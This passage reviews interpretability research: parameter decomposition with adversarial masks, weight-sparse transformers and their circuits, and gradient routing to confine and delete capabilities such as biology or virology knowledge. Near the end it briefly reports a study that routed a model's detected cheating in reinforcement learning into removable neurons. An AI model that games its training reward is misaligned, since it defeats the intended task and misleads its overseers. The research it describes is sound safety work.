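*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced memory use by making each part a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. Like a K-FAC component, each of these subcomponents has one input direction and one output direction. A 768 × 3,072 matrix has 2.4 million weights, but each of its subcomponents takes only 3,840 numbers to store. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which superposition requires. Subcomponents that the network always uses together can later be grouped into one larger component.

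They also replaced the gradient estimates with actual ablations. For each input, small trained networks predict the importance *g* of every subcomponent, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If *g* is 0, it can end up at any strength from zero to full. Training penalises changes in the network's output, but it also penalises high values of *g*, so it marks as many subcomponents as possible as removable.

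Random masking is a stricter test than removing all the unneeded parts at once. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the output by 5. Random masking can detect this dependence, so both have to count as important.

The method recovered the pentagon model's five directions almost perfectly, with lengths within about 1% of the originals. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested a version of the model with an inserted identity matrix, which passes two numbers through unchanged. The method used only two subcomponents for this matrix, although more were available.

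In the network with 100 functions, both methods found 100 parts in the matrix that leads into the neurons, but their results differed for the matrix that leads out of them. Braun and colleagues had found about 100 components there, roughly one per function. The stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that were active together on every input, which amounts to a single component.

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a bad choice of *k*. But their method also splits this matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function when the penalty on importance is too high. They reject that solution because it reproduces the network's output less accurately. This is reasonable, but they did not know the right answer for this matrix in advance, so the experiment does not confirm either method on it.

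### Searching for the worst mask

Random masks rarely include the most damaging combination of removals. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that, after training with random masks alone, removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents could make the output worse than random. Their adversarial method therefore adds a second set of masks, in which gradient steps adjust *r* to maximise the error while the main training adjusts the subcomponents to keep it small.

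An unrestricted adversarial search would be too strict. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents that do nothing useful on a given input each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, in roughly equal numbers. Together they typically shift it by about 0.3, but removing only the negative ones would shift it by about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore reuse the same adversarial choices across many inputs, which favours systematic faults over noise in a single text.

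Two of the method's five losses penalise output errors, one under random masks and one under adversarial masks. A third penalises high importance, and a fourth penalises the difference between each original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. The method treats this difference as one more removable part, so the parts always add up exactly to the original weights.

The remaining loss discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. If a subcomponent is fully important on *n* tokens, it costs

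n log₂(1 + n)

One subcomponent used on 8 tokens has a penalty of 25.4, compared with a total of 18.6 for two subcomponents used on 4 tokens each. Splitting a subcomponent with two functions therefore lowers the loss if those functions are used on different tokens.

### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed the 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold 28 million weights, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they started with, 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) had an importance above zero for a given token.

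| Parts of the model in use | Loss | Share of original training that reaches the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important subcomponents, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

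Running only the 205 important subcomponents raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which increases perplexity by about 26%. The original model reached that loss after 11.8% of its training. The subcomponents are enough for a working language model, but it lacks what the original learned in the rest of its training.

The decomposition also fails under a long enough adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original ones using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25.3 after 160. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8. Some parts that the method labels unneeded can therefore badly damage the output in the wrong combination.

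Many subcomponents have recognisable roles. In the second layer's attention, one responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and several to opening angle brackets. Most attention subcomponents are spread across several heads. One of them, important on 97% of tokens, directs attention to recent tokens. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends to them. Other subcomponents remain polysemantic, including one in the first feed-forward block that responds to both female names and scientific text.

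### Six parts that suffice and 150 that matter

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with 58.6% probability. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents that could make this prediction with all the others set to zero. Six were enough, and using only these raised the probability to 89.5%. Four of them carry information about the princess's gender to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

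When adversarial masks turned some of the other subcomponents back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. The six subcomponents can produce "her", but they cannot suppress the other words the rest of the model would predict. A second search, which included adversarial masks, kept 150 subcomponents. With all 150 intact, adversarial masks still reduced the probability to 44.3%.

A related problem appeared when the model had to close an angled bracket. Removing the second layer's attention outputs at the final position cut the probability of the correct bracket from 54.7% to 1.5%. But in a pruned version of the model, with the supposedly unneeded subcomponents set to zero, the same removal left the probability near 100%. Someone who tested only the pruned version would have concluded that these outputs were irrelevant.

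Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this problem affects much of the earlier research on subnetworks, which used simple masks. Their examples support this for sufficiency tests that set everything outside the subnetwork to zero. A subnetwork can outperform the full model on a task, as the six subcomponents did, because the mask has removed the competing predictions.

### Rewriting a part by hand

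If a subcomponent has a clear role, researchers should be able to edit that role directly. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They found six subcomponents in the third layer's down-projection that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. In one of these subcomponents, they replaced the direction it writes with a direction that favours the letter "o". The edit changed only 768 numbers and required no training.

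For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but other text more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable case, because the model has a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

The edit is good evidence that the direction this subcomponent reads detects emoticons, but it gives no evidence about how the model normally completes them, because it discarded the direction the subcomponent originally wrote. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, tried training instead of a manual edit. Results improved when the author trained only the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German.

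### The network or the objective?

A method that rewards sparse and simple parts may return them even if the network doesn't work that way. For example, one could invent a separate component for each training text, with each component reproducing the model's output on its text. Only one component would be active at a time, but the result would be a lookup table that explains nothing about the network.

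Bushnaq and colleagues reply that their masks rule this out. The masks could switch on the components for all the other texts at any time, which would ruin the output. They also repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number in use, counted slightly differently from above, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which are wide, sparse networks trained to imitate a layer, the number of units in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

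The individual subcomponents vary much more between random seeds than their number does. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in a run with a different seed and found an average cosine similarity of 0.28. Identical directions in weight space would score 1, and untrained subcomponents score 0.01. The directions that subcomponents read and write matched better, at 0.52 and 0.48 respectively. Two kinds of transcoder, trained in the usual way, scored 0.61 and 0.81.

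They answer that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions rather than a single correct one. That is plausible, since many different weight settings can compute the same function. But it weakens any claim that the model handles a particular task in a particular subcomponent, because another run might divide the computation differently. They also concede that they have no general measure of simplicity, and that counting directions and penalising frequent use are only stand-ins for one.

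### Settings and cost

The adversarial method still needs careful tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the penalty on importance and the learning rates for the decomposition and the adversarial search usually take the most work. If the penalty is too high, reconstructions are poor, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents stay active. The figure of 205 active subcomponents per token therefore depends partly on how much accuracy the researchers were willing to lose.

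The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The network that predicts importance is an eight-layer transformer whose published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to analyse. The decomposition used 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the original model's training, but each step requires several passes through that model as well as a run of the larger network.

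Bushnaq and colleagues expect to reduce the compute required through better engineering and a more effective adversarial search, or by decomposing a model only for the kind of text under study. In a post narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Their results do not yet test this claim, since Llama 3 8B has about 120 times as many parameters as the model they decomposed. Other researchers avoid decomposition by training networks with sparse weights from the start.

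### How much of the network one prediction uses

The 24 matrices have at most 768 independent directions each, or 18,432 in total. On an average token, 205 subcomponents are active, equal to about 1% of that total. Describing those subcomponents takes at most 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the 28 million weights. But a subcomponent can involve every entry of its matrix, and on average eight or nine are active in each matrix, so nearly every weight may contribute to processing a token.

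A prediction also depends on earlier tokens through attention. At 205 subcomponents per token, the three words "The princess lost" would involve about 600 uses. The search with adversarial masks kept 150 of these, about a quarter, for predicting "her".

The subcomponents outside the active set also matter collectively. Turning them all back on lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.72, and even setting them to random strengths lowers it to 2.84. So the model's full accuracy seems to depend on a few hundred directions that contribute strongly to each token and thousands more that contribute a little.

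## Training networks so that few weights carry each behaviour

Parameter decomposition looks for separable parts in a network that wasn't trained to have them. Researchers can also encourage such parts during training, either by forcing most weights to be zero or by reserving some weights for a chosen capability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small transformers trained on Python code.

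### Keeping most weights at zero

After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep falls gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Training still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if a single step makes it larger than the smallest weight that would otherwise be kept.

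A neuron in a weight-sparse model reads from and writes to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many neurons or dimensions would use up scarce connections, so training favours keeping each concept in one place.

To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes and edges, which are the non-zero weights that connect the nodes. A node is a neuron, one entry of an attention head's query, key or value vector, or one dimension of the residual stream where a block reads or writes it.

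The search uses gradient descent to learn a mask over the nodes, penalising both the task loss and the number of nodes kept. It fixes each removed node at its mean activation (mean ablation). The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which a model would reach by giving the right token a probability of 86% every time.

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. They were also necessary for the task, since ablating only their nodes severely damaged performance.

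Gao and colleagues measure circuit size mainly in edges, which probably exaggerates the difference between sparse and dense models. In a dense matrix, every input node in the circuit connects to every output node, so the number of edges grows much faster than the number of nodes. Drori (2026) counted nodes instead in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, using models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third only some of them did, and the difference was smaller.

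### Closing a string and counting brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron is positive after any opening quotation mark, while another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head's query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which makes the matching closing mark more likely.

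These two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. A person could therefore trace all their connections by hand, which would be impractical for a neuron with thousands of non-zero weights.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Other tokens lower the average, so a long nested list could lead the model to predict one closing bracket instead of two. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full sparse model fails on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which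 is some evidence that they also rely on an average.

### Circuits that the model may not use

Drori's main criticism is of the search for circuits. In one test, Drori changed a pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The original task needed about 10 nodes. Learning a mask can thus create a behaviour as well as reveal one, as the supermasks from lottery-ticket research also showed.

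Another task used prompts such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be a pronoun matching the gender of the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Only the first strategy works when both names have the same gender, and the full model got 81% of those prompts right. Of 100 searches with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits got almost every same-gender prompt wrong.

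Normalisation partly explains why the pruned circuits are so small, as it partly explains self-repair. When most nodes are removed, it enlarges the remaining signals, so a weak signal can look decisive. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages might have given more faithful ones. The results are therefore weaker evidence against Gao and colleagues' own circuits, which also passed a test of necessity and, for brackets, predicted new errors. Drori's results still show that a circuit can't be assumed faithful just because it is small, readable and has a low task loss. Drori concludes that the problem is in the search for circuits rather than in sparse training.

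### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit describes what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do other things on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether a short description can predict where a single weight matters across all the text a model handles.

They set one feed-forward weight to zero and recorded how much the model's predictions changed at each token. They then gave the most affected passages to Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, which wrote 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, each returning true or false for a token in its context. One function returns true for the words "import" and "from".

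A function is scored by comparing four losses: L₀, with the model intact; L₁, with the weight removed everywhere; L_true, with the weight active only where the function returns true; and L_false, with the weight active only where the function returns false.

recovery = 1 − (L_true − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_false − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If keeping the weight only on "import" and "from" gives a loss of 2.3401, that undoes 90% of the increase, so recovery is 0.9. If keeping it everywhere else gives 2.3408, that undoes 20%, so the inverse is 0.2. The function's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which here is 0.8. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75.

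The inverse is meant to exclude descriptions that are too broad, but it isn't enough alone, because a function that always returns true gets a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore also reject functions that return true for more than half of all tokens. A function that returns true for a random half of tokens would score only about 0.5.

The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed. In the strict test, the average score on ten new text samples had to be at least 0.75 and reliably higher than an uninformative description would get.

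| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Part of the difference may still come from measurement noise, since weights in dense models tend to have smaller effects. Among weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001, about a quarter passed in the sparse models, but the dense models had very few such weights.

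The strict test leaves 85% to 90% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models unexplained. Many of these weights have effects too small to measure reliably, and others may follow rules that a short function about nearby tokens cannot express, so the result does not mean that all of them do several unrelated jobs. One weight in the circuit for closing strings scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use up to eight previous tokens. Pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although they were always higher for the sparse models.

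Even a successful description of a weight covers only when the weight matters, not what it contributes, but it can be more precise than a description of a whole neuron. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its nine non-zero input weights include separate weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### The cost of sparsity and the way back to dense models

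Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the zeros scattered among a sparse model's weights prevent this. On Nvidia's H100, the units for dense matrix multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

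Reducing the number of non-zero weights in a fixed architecture makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights improves both circuit size and capability, because the non-zero weights can be placed among more possible connections. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect this kind of training to produce frontier models.

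Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to study a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small maps that translate activations between the two models before each attention and feed-forward layer. The bridges are trained so that a computation can start in one model and finish in the other while still producing the dense model's usual predictions. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. These edits show that the dense model has a usable direction for each feature, but not that it processes the feature through a circuit as small as the sparse model's.

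*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a dense model that is already trained. It replaces a weight matrix W with a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each intermediate unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small with sparse ones. The loss was 3.90 at first and fell to 3.44 after they trained the non-zero entries further. A model that was sparse from the start, with about the same number of active weights, had a loss of 3.45. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, not counting the text that originally trained GPT-2, while the model that was sparse from the start used 2.9 billion. Both models had about a third as many active weights as the original matrices, so this comparison provides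 little evidence about models that keep one weight in 1,000.

The method also worked on single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, where its circuits needed fewer edges than those from other methods. Exact factorisations with dense factors also needed more edges than the sparse ones, so the advantage came from sparsity and not from adding intermediate units. But the sparse factors only approximate W and, as with parameter decomposition, need not be unique.

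### Reserving weights for a capability

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that, unlike sparse training, determines which weights will handle which task. Gradient routing controls which parts of a network learn from which training examples, so that developers can later delete the part that learned an unwanted capability.

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that, whenever the next word was "California", gradients in the middle layers could pass through only one dimension of the residual stream. The words most closely aligned with that dimension after training included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the restriction applied only to "California". Adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California.

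Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every block for the material to be removed, and treat three kinds of training text differently:

| Text | Part of the network that makes the prediction | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All of it | Reserved weights only |
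| Labelled as wanted | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All of it | All weights |

For unwanted text, the method computes all gradients as usual, then zeroes those of the unreserved weights before the update. Deleting the reserved weights after training removes the capability. The procedure in the second row is as important as the one in the first, because it trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights.

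Cloud and colleagues had instead blocked gradients at the activations. This also changes the learning signal for earlier layers, and it doesn't fully confine what the network learns from the unwanted text, because a neuron's down-projection weights can still update when the gradient flowing back into the neuron is blocked.

### Compared with filtering the data

An alternative is to leave unwanted text out of the training data. Shilov and colleagues compared this filtering with reserving weights for the unwanted subject, which was biology, in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block for biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

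At any given loss on general subjects, gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. The model also retained more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than it did with the strict filter. But it learned more slowly, as if it had been trained with about 5% to 6% less compute.

Masking can work better than filtering because labels are imperfect. An article about medicine may contain a lot of biology, and if the filter misses it, the whole network learns from it. With masking, the reserved weights already help predict the biological passages, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

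Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted language. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the information in the unlabelled text had therefore leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

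The gradients fit this explanation. Even without masking, Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved weights than English text did. For comparison, Cloud and colleagues also tested a design that sends unwanted and wanted text through separate feed-forward modules. It failed whenever some labels were missing, because unlabelled unwanted text went through the module for wanted text and could not use what the module for unwanted text had learned.

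Filtering is harder to beat when the labels are perfect. In Cloud and colleagues' main test, where every unwanted story was labelled, the models trained on filtered data resisted retraining best. The routed models were also worse at ordinary stories, and they got worse as more text was routed.

### Can the model learn it again?

Deleting weights may only hide a capability, as further training showed after researchers deleted the weights behind harmful answers. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained their edited models on biology until the models matched an unedited one.

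| How biology was removed | Training steps to relearn it | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

RMU, a standard method that disrupts a finished model's internal representation of the unwanted material, was much easier to undo than the masking. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and the masked model needed about two-thirds of that amount to catch up. This is strong evidence that most of the knowledge was gone. But some of the resistance may come from the masked model's slightly worse general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less-trained model of equal ability from the weak filter, the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages.

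An earlier test on a larger model isolated the behaviour less well. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so they mattered for much more than virology. Brief further training on web text, then on two virology examples, reduced the increases to 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on web text.

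Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small removable module to each feed-forward block for every restricted subject, including virology and cybersecurity. One training run can then replace training several models on differently filtered data, and its results stayed close to those of filtering at every model size.

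In a test on children's stories, a model with one topic's module removed was as good at that topic as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model that had never seen the topic matched an ordinary model 65% of the way through. Most of what a model needs for a story about a deadline also helps with other stories, so neither removing the module nor leaving the topic out of training can eliminate it without making the model worse at those other stories.

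Gradient routing also works after pretraining. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) directed learning from detected cheating into added neurons. Deleting those neurons from an 8-billion-parameter model almost eliminated its cheating while preserving its improvement on the intended task.

### What ordinary training lacks

These experiments show that a network can keep a capability in a small, removable set of weights, but ordinary training lacks the conditions that produced this result. In gradient masking, the labels determine which weights start learning the capability, and making predictions without the reserved weights keeps other abilities from depending on them. Absorption might still occur in ordinary networks, since existing features reduce the error that other weights would learn to correct. But nothing would stop unrelated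 abilities from using the same features, so even if a capability were concentrated in a few weights, removing them could damage those abilities too.

Sparse models need much more compute than dense ones, which suggests that dense networks benefit from sharing weights between tasks. The extra compute is a poor measure of this sharing, though, because some of it is due to unsuitable hardware and to training methods that leave many neurons unused.

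Ordinary networks may also be sparser than they appear when sparsity is measured in neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits of feed-forward neurons are as sparse as circuits of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent activations with a few active features. But a circuit with few neurons can still involve many thousands of weights, whereas the circuit that closes a string in the sparse model uses nine weights.
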